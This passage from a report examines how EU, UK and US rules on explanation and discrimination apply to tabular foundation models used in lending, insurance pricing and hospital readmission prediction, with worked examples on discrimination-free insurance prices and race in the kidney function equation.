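Barr had raised related concerns in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2023). He warned of "digital redlining", in which advertisers choose their audience by a characteristic that correlates with a protected one, and said that an opaque model increases such risks. He described explainability as the degree to which a bank can understand how data and variables inform its credit decisions. This understanding goes further than an adverse action notice, because a bank could list the right factors for F without understanding why hours matter to its model. The speech does not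 bind banks, however, and neither warning implies that supervisors expect them to examine activations.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

In the EU, a right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the applicant's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the lender must let the applicant request human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

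Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have clarified these provisions. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation, because the agency would say it had made no decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

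The judgment makes it hard for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. It could also extend to a vendor that produces scores for many lenders. A bank that runs TabPFN on its own past loans must provide the explanation itself. If it uses a distilled copy to make the decision, it must explain the copy.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

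F's lender could provide that. If she had worked 40 hours a week instead of 24, her predicted risk in March would have been 20 percent and she would have received the loan. The lender should probably add that the model compared her with past borrowers, since this is part of the procedure it applied. An American notice would not need to mention this. But the GDPR does not require a ranked list of principal reasons, and an explanation that gives only one change can leave out others that would have helped F just as much.

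A statement that working hours affected a decision is equally true whether hours matter because of income or because they reveal sex, so it does not expose a proxy. The Court's ruling on trade secrets may be more useful, because a firm that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. An authority with access to the model and its context rows could have experts run tests that F could not.

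From November 20, 2026, EU countries must also apply a revised Consumer Credit Directive, which gives people a right to human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. The directive forbids lenders from basing the assessment on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, but it is less clear about proxies for such data.

European applicants have the clearest advantage over American ones in discrimination law. EU directives on race and sex apply to services such as loans and prohibit indirect discrimination even without proof of intent. If using the Northside postcode puts a racial group at a particular disadvantage, the lender must show that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. No EU directive gives the same protection against age discrimination in lending, although national laws may.

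### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The company that puts such a system into service under its own name must manage its risks, govern its data, document it, keep logs, and make human oversight possible. A lender must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. If a decision significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives them a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this right.

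A bank that builds a credit-scoring system around TabPFN would probably be its provider under the Act, even though another company trained the network. The Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, but it exempts most free and open-source components. The bank could use this agreement to obtain activations from a hosted model, or to have the vendor run probes and interventions.

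The Act's data rules do not fit in-context learning well. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination. But the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and a lender's context rows do not change any weights. On a literal reading, TabPFN-3's training data are artificial tables that contain no data about people, and the records of real past borrowers are input data. The user of a system must ensure only that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. A regulator would have good reason to reject this reading, since context rows serve the same purpose as training data in a boosted-tree model. Until a regulator does so, a careful lender should examine its context rows as though they were training data.

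A lender needs data on race to test for racial bias, but the GDPR normally restricts the use of such data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, including race, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not special categories under the GDPR, so a lender can test for bias on those attributes under the ordinary data protection rules.

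Under these conditions, a lender whose vendor hosts the model should ask for the activations and train the probe itself, because sending borrowers' race to the vendor would break the ban on sharing. The deletion requirement is a bigger problem, because a probe for race needs retraining whenever the context rows change, and the lender may have had to delete the labels after the previous correction. It would then need to collect them again or justify keeping them longer.

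The duties for credit-scoring systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027. The Commission's proposal also extends the permission to process sensitive data for bias detection to systems that are not high-risk and to organisations that use the systems. Until December 2027, Creditplus and other EU lenders have to rely mainly on the GDPR, consumer credit law and discrimination law.

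### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Financial Conduct Authority applies its general rules, notably the Consumer Duty, to lenders that use AI. Since 2023, the Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, expects large banks to validate and monitor their models, including those that use AI.

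The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the British version of Article 22 by allowing firms to make significant automated decisions on more grounds, with tighter limits where sensitive data are involved. Firms must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The EU court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

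The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination in services, so British lenders have to justify neutral criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An exception lets financial firms use age when they assess risk, provided they rely on relevant information from a reasonably reliable source. A claim about the Northside postcode would almost certainly have to proceed as indirect discrimination, because British courts define direct discrimination by proxy narrowly.

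## Explanation and discrimination rules in insurance

Insurers charge people according to their risk, so insurance law has long accepted price differences that would look suspect elsewhere. US rating laws traditionally forbid "unfair discrimination", meaning price differences that differences in expected cost do not justify. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explains the benchmark, actuarial fairness, under which a premium equals the customer's expected losses. A proxy that helps predict claims passes this test, even if it closely tracks race or sex.

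Legislators have banned insurers from using some attributes, but which ones depends on the type of insurance and the place. EU insurers may not charge women and men different premiums. Many US states allow life and car insurers to price by sex, though California forbids it for car insurance. Health insurers on the US individual market may not vary premiums by sex, but they may charge older adults up to three times as much as younger ones. So if an auditor finds that an insurer's model relies on age, that reliance may be lawful.

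### The discrimination-free price

Suppose a car insurer operates in a country that forbids pricing by sex. Its customers are 600 women and 400 men, and their expected claims depend on sex and engine size. The figures are invented, and claims are in euros a year.

| Engine | Women | Expected claims per woman | Men | Expected claims per man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 | 300 | 100 | 420 |
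| Large | 100 | 400 | 300 | 600 |

If the insurer drops the sex column, its best prediction for each engine size is the average over the people who drive such cars. With $\mu(x,d)$ for the expected claims of a person with features $x$ and protected attribute $d$, that price is

$$\mu(x)=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d\mid x).$$

The weights $P(d\mid x)$ are the problem. Three quarters of large-engine drivers are men, so the formula treats everyone with a large engine as three-quarters male. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, replace these weights with ones that do not depend on the other features:

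$$\mu^*(x)=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P^*(d).$$

The usual choice for $P^*$ is each group's share of all customers, here 60 percent women and 40 percent men.

| Engine | Price with the sex column dropped | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 320 | 348 |
| Large | 550 | 480 |

Dropping the column makes a large engine €230 more expensive to insure than a small one, for the same reason that postcode gained a coefficient in the Northside example. The discrimination-free price difference is €132, the engine's own effect averaged over women (€100) and men (€180). The other €98 is charged because drivers with large engines are more likely to be men.

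An insurer can calculate this price by averaging a tabular foundation model's outputs with weights of 60 and 40 percent, using the kind of averaging that Robertson and colleagues tested. The insurer needs to know the sex of past customers but not of the new one.

Proxies raise the price for a woman with a large engine. Her expected claims are €400, and she pays €550 if the insurer drops the column, but €480 under the discrimination-free formula. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025) sorts policyholders by this kind of "proxy vulnerability" before the insurer sets its final prices. In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) measure proxy discrimination as the distance between an insurer's prices and the nearest set of prices free of it.

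### Objections to the formula

The formula requires data on protected attributes, which many insurers do not have. EU insurers usually know their customers' sex, but few insurers anywhere record race or ethnicity. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) offer a partial solution in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*. Their neural network receives only the unprotected features. It produces a separate price for each group and also predicts the protected attribute, which lets it learn from customers whose group is unknown. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every customer's group was known, and much more accurate when many customers' groups were unknown. Another approach randomly alters customers' answers about their group at a known rate, so that the insurer can correct its averages without knowing any customer's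 group.

Discrimination-free premiums may also fail to cover claims. In the example, they bring in only €400,800 against expected claims of €412,000, because being male raises costs more among people with large engines. Raising the weight on men from 40 to about 47 percent would close the gap. Competition is a harder problem, because a rival that merely drops the sex column can offer small-engine drivers €320 instead of €348 and still break even. The first insurer would be left with the large-engine drivers and lose €70 on each. The formula is therefore much easier to adopt if a regulator imposes it on all insurers.

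Sparse data are also a problem. If almost no women in the portfolio drive a certain car, the model has to extrapolate to estimate the cost of insuring a woman who does. A network with few relevant context rows may estimate this cost badly, and the error carries through the averaging step.

The formula also leaves a gap between the groups' average premiums, since men would pay €447 and women €370. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, gives a starker example of the conflict. In it, a claim's expected value is $X_1$, and a second feature, $X_2$, affects only how widely claims vary. The protected attribute has a correlation of 0.1 with $X_1$ and 0.9 with $X_2$ but adds no information about claims once both are known. The obvious price is $X_1$, yet it fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Strict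 demographic parity would forbid this insurer to use $X_1$ at all, while a competitor whose customers happened to show no such correlation could still use it.

Predictive parity requires that, among people who pay the same price, claims have the same distribution in every group. The failure here is less troubling than it sounds, because only the spread of claims differs between groups. Average claims still equal the price in every group, so the calibration check described earlier would not detect a problem.

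A more basic disagreement is whether prices should depend on features shaped by past discrimination. If discrimination has lowered a group's credit scores, and credit scores predict claims equally well in every group, the formula still lets credit scores affect the price. Lindholm and colleagues designed it only to remove inference about the protected attribute, so someone who objects to unequal outcomes needs a different rule.

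### Colorado and New York

None of the main regulatory texts prescribes the discrimination-free price. They also differ in what they require instead:

| Text | Outcome tests | Proxy analysis | Reasons for the customer | Records for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 21-169 and Regulation 10-1-1 | For race, under separate testing rules | No general duty | Enough to act on an adverse decision | Full documentation and a yearly report |
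| New York, Circular Letter No. 7 | Expected | Expected for external data | Specific reasons and data sources | Expected |
| NAIC model bulletin | Encouraged | Not specified | Notice that AI is in use | A written program |
| NAIC evaluation tool (draft) | Questions about tests already done | None | None | Answers to questionnaires |
| *Test-Achats* and EU guidelines | None | Whether a factor matters in its own right | None | None |
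| EIOPA's 2025 opinion | Expected where the stakes justify them | Not specified | A simple explanation | Expected |

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, departs furthest from the traditional meaning of unfair discrimination. It covers external data and models that correlate with a protected class and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for that class. The outcome is unlawful if it exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including expected losses. An insurer can therefore lawfully charge one group a higher premium, but it has to be able to show that losses account for the difference.

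The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) contains the governance rules, which have applied to life insurers since 2023 and to car insurers and health plans since October 2025. Life insurers report every December, and the others every July. Each insurer must keep an inventory of its models with version control, explain material changes, monitor for drift and describe its discrimination tests. After an adverse decision, it must give the customer the information needed "to take meaningful action". If a model informs a health plan's decision to refuse treatment, a medical provider must remain ultimately responsible.

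The statute protects many characteristics, including sex, religion and disability, but the regulation's framework focuses on racial discrimination. The regulation mentions quantitative tests but does not specify any. They might resemble the tests in a draft that the Division circulated for life insurers in 2023, which would audit outputs in two steps. Insurers would first estimate race from names and addresses and compare approval rates and premiums. If a significant gap reached 5 percentage points in approvals or 5 percent in premiums, they would then test individual external variables.

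The regulation also leaves a gap, because it covers models only if they use external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, education or readings from a device in the car. An insurer that gave TabPFN only age, mileage and past accidents would just have to attest that it uses no such data, although a combination of those columns could still act as a proxy for a protected attribute.

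A covered insurer should list each set of context rows as a separate version in its inventory. In most US states, car insurers also have to file their rates with the regulator, so refreshing those rows would probably require a new filing if it changed premiums. A distilled model with a fixed set of rules would be much easier to file.

New York's Department of Financial Services issued Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. A circular letter sets out how the department understands existing law, in this case for underwriting and pricing with AI or external data. Gaul and Potesky (2024), in *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*, describe a three-step assessment. The insurer

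1. checks whether the model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class or on similarly situated customers;
2. if it does, looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation;
3. if it finds one, searches for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet its business needs.

An insurer that finds no alternative must search again at least once a year, according to Mayer Brown (2024). Results from credit suggest the search is often worthwhile. Alcarva reweighted training records to offset group differences, which raised the adverse impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points.

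Insurers can run the assessment with group labels they hold or can reasonably infer, but inferred labels are subject to the errors of inferred race described earlier. The department suggests measures such as the adverse impact ratio. It also suggests using sensitivity analysis or Shapley values to look for "drivers of disparity", the variables behind a gap. *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) discusses a separate proxy assessment for external data.

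New York also expects insurers to explain the logical relationship between each variable and a customer's risk. This goes further than an adverse action notice in lending, which doesn't have to explain why a factor matters. An insurer that charged more for part-time work would need a reason to think that part-time workers cost more to insure, and a pattern the network found in the context rows would hardly be enough.

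### The NAIC's bulletin and questionnaire

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state insurance regulators, published a model bulletin on AI in 2023 for states to adopt, and about half had done so by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written program for governing AI and should tell customers when AI is in use. They are also encouraged to test for errors and bias, but the bulletin does not prescribe a particular test.

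The newer evaluation tool, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, gives examiners a set of optional questionnaires. Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, began a pilot in March 2026, and the NAIC planned to adopt a final version at its fall meeting. Version 5.0 appears in the August papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Examiners can use it to ask

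- how many models affect consumers directly, with separate counts for generalized linear models (the industry's traditional regressions), generative AI and everything else;
- how the insurer tests each high-risk model for unfair discrimination, and when it last did so;
- whether a vendor built the model, and whether the insurer can modify it;
- whether the model uses any of 24 listed types of data, among them race, geocoding, job history and voice analysis.

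A tabular foundation model doesn't fit neatly into these forms. The draft defines "externally trained models" as pretrained models that a third party developed on outside data, and "internally trained models" as those developed from the insurer's own data. TabPFN falls partly under each definition, because its weights are externally trained but its context rows are the insurer's own data. The data questionnaire covers training and test data, so an insurer reading it literally could omit its context rows, much as a lender could under the AI Act. Examiners would do better to ask for context rows explicitly.

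### The European Union

In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums if statistics supported the difference. The ban has applied to new contracts since December 21, 2012. It covers only sex, so insurers may still price by age unless national law forbids it.

The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment allow factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size in car insurance, as long as they are true risk factors in their own right. The engine in the example above qualifies because it raises expected claims for both sexes. The guidelines do not settle whether the insurer may charge €230 for it or only €132. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance pricing*, read EU law as requiring that sex affect prices "neither directly nor indirectly", which favours the lower figure. But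 the guidelines give insurers no formula, and an insurer could argue that a genuine risk factor may enter the price with whatever weight the data give it.

The guidelines also let insurers keep collecting data on customers' sex for purposes such as internal pricing and reserves. This removes the main practical obstacle to calculating the discrimination-free price with respect to sex, but not ethnicity.

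The AI Act classifies risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, with duties like those for credit scoring. In August 2025, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI governance and risk management that covers most other uses, including car and home insurance. It interprets existing insurance law for national supervisors and creates no new obligations. Under the opinion, insurers should assess how much harm a system could do and scale their controls to match. Those controls include removing bias from data where reasonable, monitoring outcomes and keeping records that make results traceable. Insurers should be able to give supervisors a thorough explanation and customers a simple, non-technical one. If a model is too complex to explain fully, the insurer should compensate with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight.

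### Probes and interventions as evidence

A probe result would not satisfy any of these duties by itself. The Colorado and New York rules cover decisions and premiums, which a probe does not measure. A probe result could even count against a careful insurer. The multi-task network described above is trained to predict the protected attribute from its own hidden layers, so a probe would detect sex or ethnicity there about as well as the columns allow, even though the price the insurer calculates from the network's outputs is designed to be free of proxy discrimination.

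An intervention could help with New York's search for the drivers of a gap, but erasure can also remove legitimate risk information, as in the factory version of Northside. If the car insurer drops the sex column and its network represents engine size as a single coordinate, erasing sex with LEACE brings every premium to €412. This removes the whole €230 difference, including the €132 that the engine itself accounts for. To separate the two parts, the insurer needs predictions from a model that includes sex, which it can get without examining activations.

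Internal tests are more useful in New York's third step, because a network with group information erased is an alternative method. The insurer can compare the erased network's premiums and accuracy with the original's, but this would still be an output audit. An insurer could also describe a well-controlled erasure test when NAIC examiners ask how it ensures that its models are explainable, or in the records that EIOPA expects, though no supervisor appears to require such a test.

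Customers would gain little from either kind of result. Knowing that a direction in layer 9 separates women from men gives a driver nothing to act on, unlike knowing that a smaller engine would save her €132 a year.

### Using a vendor's model

An insurer remains responsible for a model it buys from a vendor. Colorado makes this explicit, though it lets the vendor send documents directly to the Division, which helps if the vendor does not want the insurer to see them. In New York, an insurer may not cite a vendor's trade secrets to justify a vague explanation of an adverse decision. Workforce Bulletin's *Insurers in the Crosshairs, Part II* discusses the contract terms the department expects, including audit rights and cooperation with regulators.

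For a tabular foundation model, an insurer should obtain

- the exact version of the weights, with notice before any change;
- the right to run the model on its own past customers, with context rows of its choosing and a column for the protected attribute;
- the context rows and settings behind each premium, if the vendor keeps them;
- a description of the pretraining data and the vendor's own test results;
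- the distilled model itself, if that is what sets the premium.

The right to choose the context rows matters most, because the insurer cannot calculate a discrimination-free price without adding the protected attribute to them. The insurer may not be able to get this right if the vendor pools claims from several insurers as context and returns only a score. The vendor, or a third party with access to the pooled rows, would then need to run the tests. The insurer needs access to activations only if it plans internal tests.

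Vendors may not agree to all this. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told the NAIC working group in August 2026 that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other controls. The NAIC is also considering a registration system for vendors whose data or models directly affect consumers. Under such a system, a supplier like Prior Labs might have to register if insurers used its models to set premiums, which would let state regulators question it directly. Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that industry comments may lead to narrower requirements.

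## Explanation and discrimination rules in clinical prediction

Doctors consider a patient's age and sex because both can change what a test result means. A clinical model that relies on them may therefore be working properly, although the same reliance in a credit model would be a warning sign. Race is harder to defend as an input because in medicine it has often stood in for causes that nobody measured. The law mostly leaves hospitals to decide when such reliance is acceptable, and it gives patients weaker rights to an explanation than it gives borrowers.

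In a hypothetical example, a US hospital uses a tabular foundation model to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. It gives the model 8,000 past discharges as context rows and a query row for each patient about to leave. The columns include age, sex, diagnoses, blood results, earlier admissions, insurance type and ZIP code, but not race. A nurse phones every patient whose predicted risk is above 25 percent.

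### Age and sex as medical evidence

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood. Doctors use it to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. The equation now standard in the United States dates from 2021:

$$\text{eGFR}=142\times\min\!\left(\tfrac{c}{\kappa},1\right)^{a}\times\max\!\left(\tfrac{c}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.200}\times0.9938^{\text{age}}\times(1.012\text{ if female}).$$

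Here $c$ is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, $\kappa$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and $a$ is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. At a creatinine level of 1.2, a 30-year-old man has an eGFR of 83 and an 80-year-old woman has an eGFR of 46. The man's kidneys are probably fine, but the woman would meet the definition of chronic kidney disease if her result persisted for three months. A readmission model that could not use age or sex would treat the two blood results alike.

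An auditor who edits the sex entry in a patient's row, or erases sex from the activations, should therefore expect the score to change. But if the hospital's doctors investigated chest pain less thoroughly in women, its records will show too little heart disease among them, and the model may underestimate their risk. An intervention measures this harmful effect together with the legitimate one, as it did with chest tubes in the X-ray models, so separating them requires medical evidence from outside the model.

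### Race in the kidney equation

The earlier 2009 version of the equation multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the studies behind it, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured filtration rate. The usual explanation was greater muscle mass, but there was little good evidence for this.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5, the 2009 equation estimated kidney function at 20.8 if he was Black and 17.9 if he was not. The 2021 equation gives 19.2 in both cases. American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or below, so under the 2009 equation the Black man had to get sicker before his waiting time could start.

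Critics of the race term also argued that race is a social category, which gives no clear answer for a patient with one Black parent. Defenders replied that removing it would make the estimates less accurate for Black patients. An estimate that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a drug such as metformin, reduce a dose of chemotherapy or turn down a willing kidney donor. Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, compared estimates with directly measured filtration rates and found these median errors:

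| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

There is evidence both for and against removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function. The old equation, which included race, overestimated Black patients' kidney function. But the difference between the errors for Black and non-Black patients grew from 3.2 to 7.5 units in the 2021 equation, which omits race. Deleting the race term without refitting the equation would have produced about the same difference, so refitting mostly divided the error between the groups.

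A task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended the new equation in September 2021. The US transplant network later told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. By early 2024, more than 14,000 of these patients had been credited with additional waiting time, averaging two years each.

A better blood test could remove most of the dilemma. Hsu and colleagues found in 2021 that estimates of kidney function based on cystatin C, a protein that depends less on muscle, were similarly accurate without a race term. Race had been a proxy for something doctors could measure but didn't routinely, the third of Prince and Schwarcz's reasons an attribute can predict an outcome. A hospital worried about race in its readmission model may gain more from adding a column for cystatin C than from erasing race from the model's activations.

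### A fault in the label

Leaving race out of a model does not help if the model predicts the wrong outcome. In a 2019 *Science* study, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm received age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically.

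The team compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, partly because they had poorer access to it. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify automatically, 46.5 percent of those who qualified this way would have been Black, instead of 17.7 percent.

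The team then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer, they found that a label combining health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84 percent.

A search for encoded race could have missed this fault. In an example with invented figures, a model predicts next year's spending from last year's spending alone, for two groups of equal size.

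| | Spending in both years | Conditions, white patients | Conditions, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier half of each group | $2,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Sicker half of each group | $6,000 | 4 | 5 |

Spending has the same distribution in both groups, so no probe can recover race from the model's activations, and erasing race changes nothing. If the care program accepts everyone with predicted spending above $5,000, the demographic parity difference is zero and the predictions are perfectly calibrated. Yet the accepted Black patients have five conditions and the accepted white patients have four. The auditor can find the problem only by comparing scores with a measure of health that the model was not trained to predict. This comparison is still an output audit, and Obermeyer and colleagues used it to find the bias.

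Readmission is a similarly flawed label. A patient who dies at home, goes to a different hospital or has no way of getting back counts as "not readmitted". If one group more often lacks transport or insurance, the context rows will make that group look healthier than it is.

Testing a different label is unusually easy with a tabular foundation model. The hospital can replace the outcome column in the context rows, for instance with "readmitted anywhere or died", and rerun the model on the same patients without any training.

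### The duty to identify and mitigate discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this to "patient care decision support tools" in section 92.210 of its regulations. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists non-AI tools such as flowcharts, formulas and calculators, so the rule covers the kidney equation as well as transformers. Health insurers, hospitals and doctors all have to comply, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

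Section 92.210 prohibits a hospital from discriminating through its use of a tool. The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected attribute and, for each one, to mitigate the risk of discrimination. The duties to identify and mitigate took effect in May 2025.

The readmission model has columns for age and sex, so the hospital must identify it, which it can do by reading the list of columns, and address the risk of discrimination. Read literally, the rule's duties to identify and mitigate would not cover a model that uses ZIP code and insurance type but has no protected columns, although the general prohibition would still apply. The algorithm Obermeyer studied would have come to a hospital's attention because it used age and sex, not because it disadvantaged Black patients.

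HHS did not ban protected attributes from clinical tools, but when it issued the rule it said race would generally deserve more scrutiny than age, which more often has a clinical basis. What counts as reasonable for a hospital depends partly on its resources, what the developer told it about possible discrimination, and whether it customised the tool. A hospital that chooses its own context rows has arguably customised the model, and cannot rely much on the developer's tests.

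These duties survived a court ruling against other parts of the 2024 rule. HHS confirmed in a June 2 notice in the Federal Register (2026) that the court vacated provisions extending sex discrimination to gender identity. Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026) describes the remaining requirements as intact.

### The end of federal model cards

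Hospitals are about to lose one source of information for meeting these duties, the disclosures that come with predictive tools in certified electronic health record software. Hospitals need federally certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programs, and more than 96 percent use it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool with this software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes", often called a model card, which cover the tool's funding, intended population, training data, validation and known risks. The attributes also included validation results by demographic group, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

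The certification office, ONC, ended this requirement in a rule called HTI-5, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026. The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet on the proposal. It ultimately removed 14, but still ended the model card requirement as proposed.

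Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports ONC's argument that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, and the reply in public comments that the real readers were hospitals' procurement, governance and safety teams. The reply is persuasive because a description of training data is useful to the committee that approves a model, even if it is no use to a nurse with a list of patients to phone. HHS still expects hospitals to look for discrimination, and they will now have to obtain the information through their contracts.

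The cards would have helped less with a tabular foundation model that a hospital runs itself, because the duty applied to developers for the tools they supplied. A truthful card for TabPFN-3 would also have described artificial tables as the training data, but the hospital's committee would need a description of the 8,000 context rows, including who is missing from them.

Hospitals can also learn from their own records of how staff respond to a model. Nonalgorithmic reports that in a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted treatment approval, the AI approved 62 percent of requests in Texas, and clinical review raised the approval rate to 84 percent. If a hospital recorded every readmission score its nurses overrode, along with the patient's race and sex, it could check whether the nurses corrected the model more often for one group.

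### What clinicians must be able to review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four conditions, given here in simplified form from the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026):

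1. it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment;
2. it works with medical information, such as symptoms or single test results;
3. it supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

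The readmission model would probably meet the first condition, because it uses single blood results rather than, for example, continuous readings from a glucose monitor. The second condition requires the relevance of patient information to be supported by well-understood and accepted sources. Kidney function easily meets this condition, but ZIP code and insurance type are harder to defend, and a network that finds its own patterns in the context rows may rely on them anyway.

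FDA oversight also depends on the time horizon of the prediction. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from a few established factors, but it would still actively oversee the same software as a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A 30-day readmission score is closer to the first case. According to the National Law Review, the agency will also consider urgency and the degree of automation when it judges whether a professional can really review a recommendation.

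For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends disclosing the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the algorithm was developed and validated, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Developers had found the 2022 version's disclosure recommendations almost impossible to meet, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and neither it nor the condition creates a general right to an explanation. A company that cannot satisfy the condition may still sell its software, but as a regulated device.

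For a patient with a 32 percent risk, the nurse could see "three admissions this year, eGFR of 46, lives alone", with a note that the model compared the patient with 8,000 earlier discharges. The note should also mention important missing entries. The nurse can use this information to judge whether a call makes sense, but not to tell whether the number of admissions also acts as a proxy for race.

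### Medical devices under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act lists credit scoring by name as high-risk. Most clinical software qualifies as high-risk through the Medical Device Regulation, which covers software intended for prediction or prognosis of disease in individual patients. If doctors use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the software normally falls into class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. An AI system that is a medical device and needs such an assessment is automatically high-risk under the AI Act.

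A readmission score that guides a patient's follow-up treatment would probably be regulated as a medical device, while one used only to plan bed numbers would not. The developer of a regulated score has much the same duties as a credit-scoring provider, and must give hospitals enough information to interpret the output. Under the Digital Omnibus, these duties begin in August 2028 for medical devices, later than for credit scoring. In a separate reform of the device rules, the European Commission has proposed that most of these duties no longer apply directly to medical devices.

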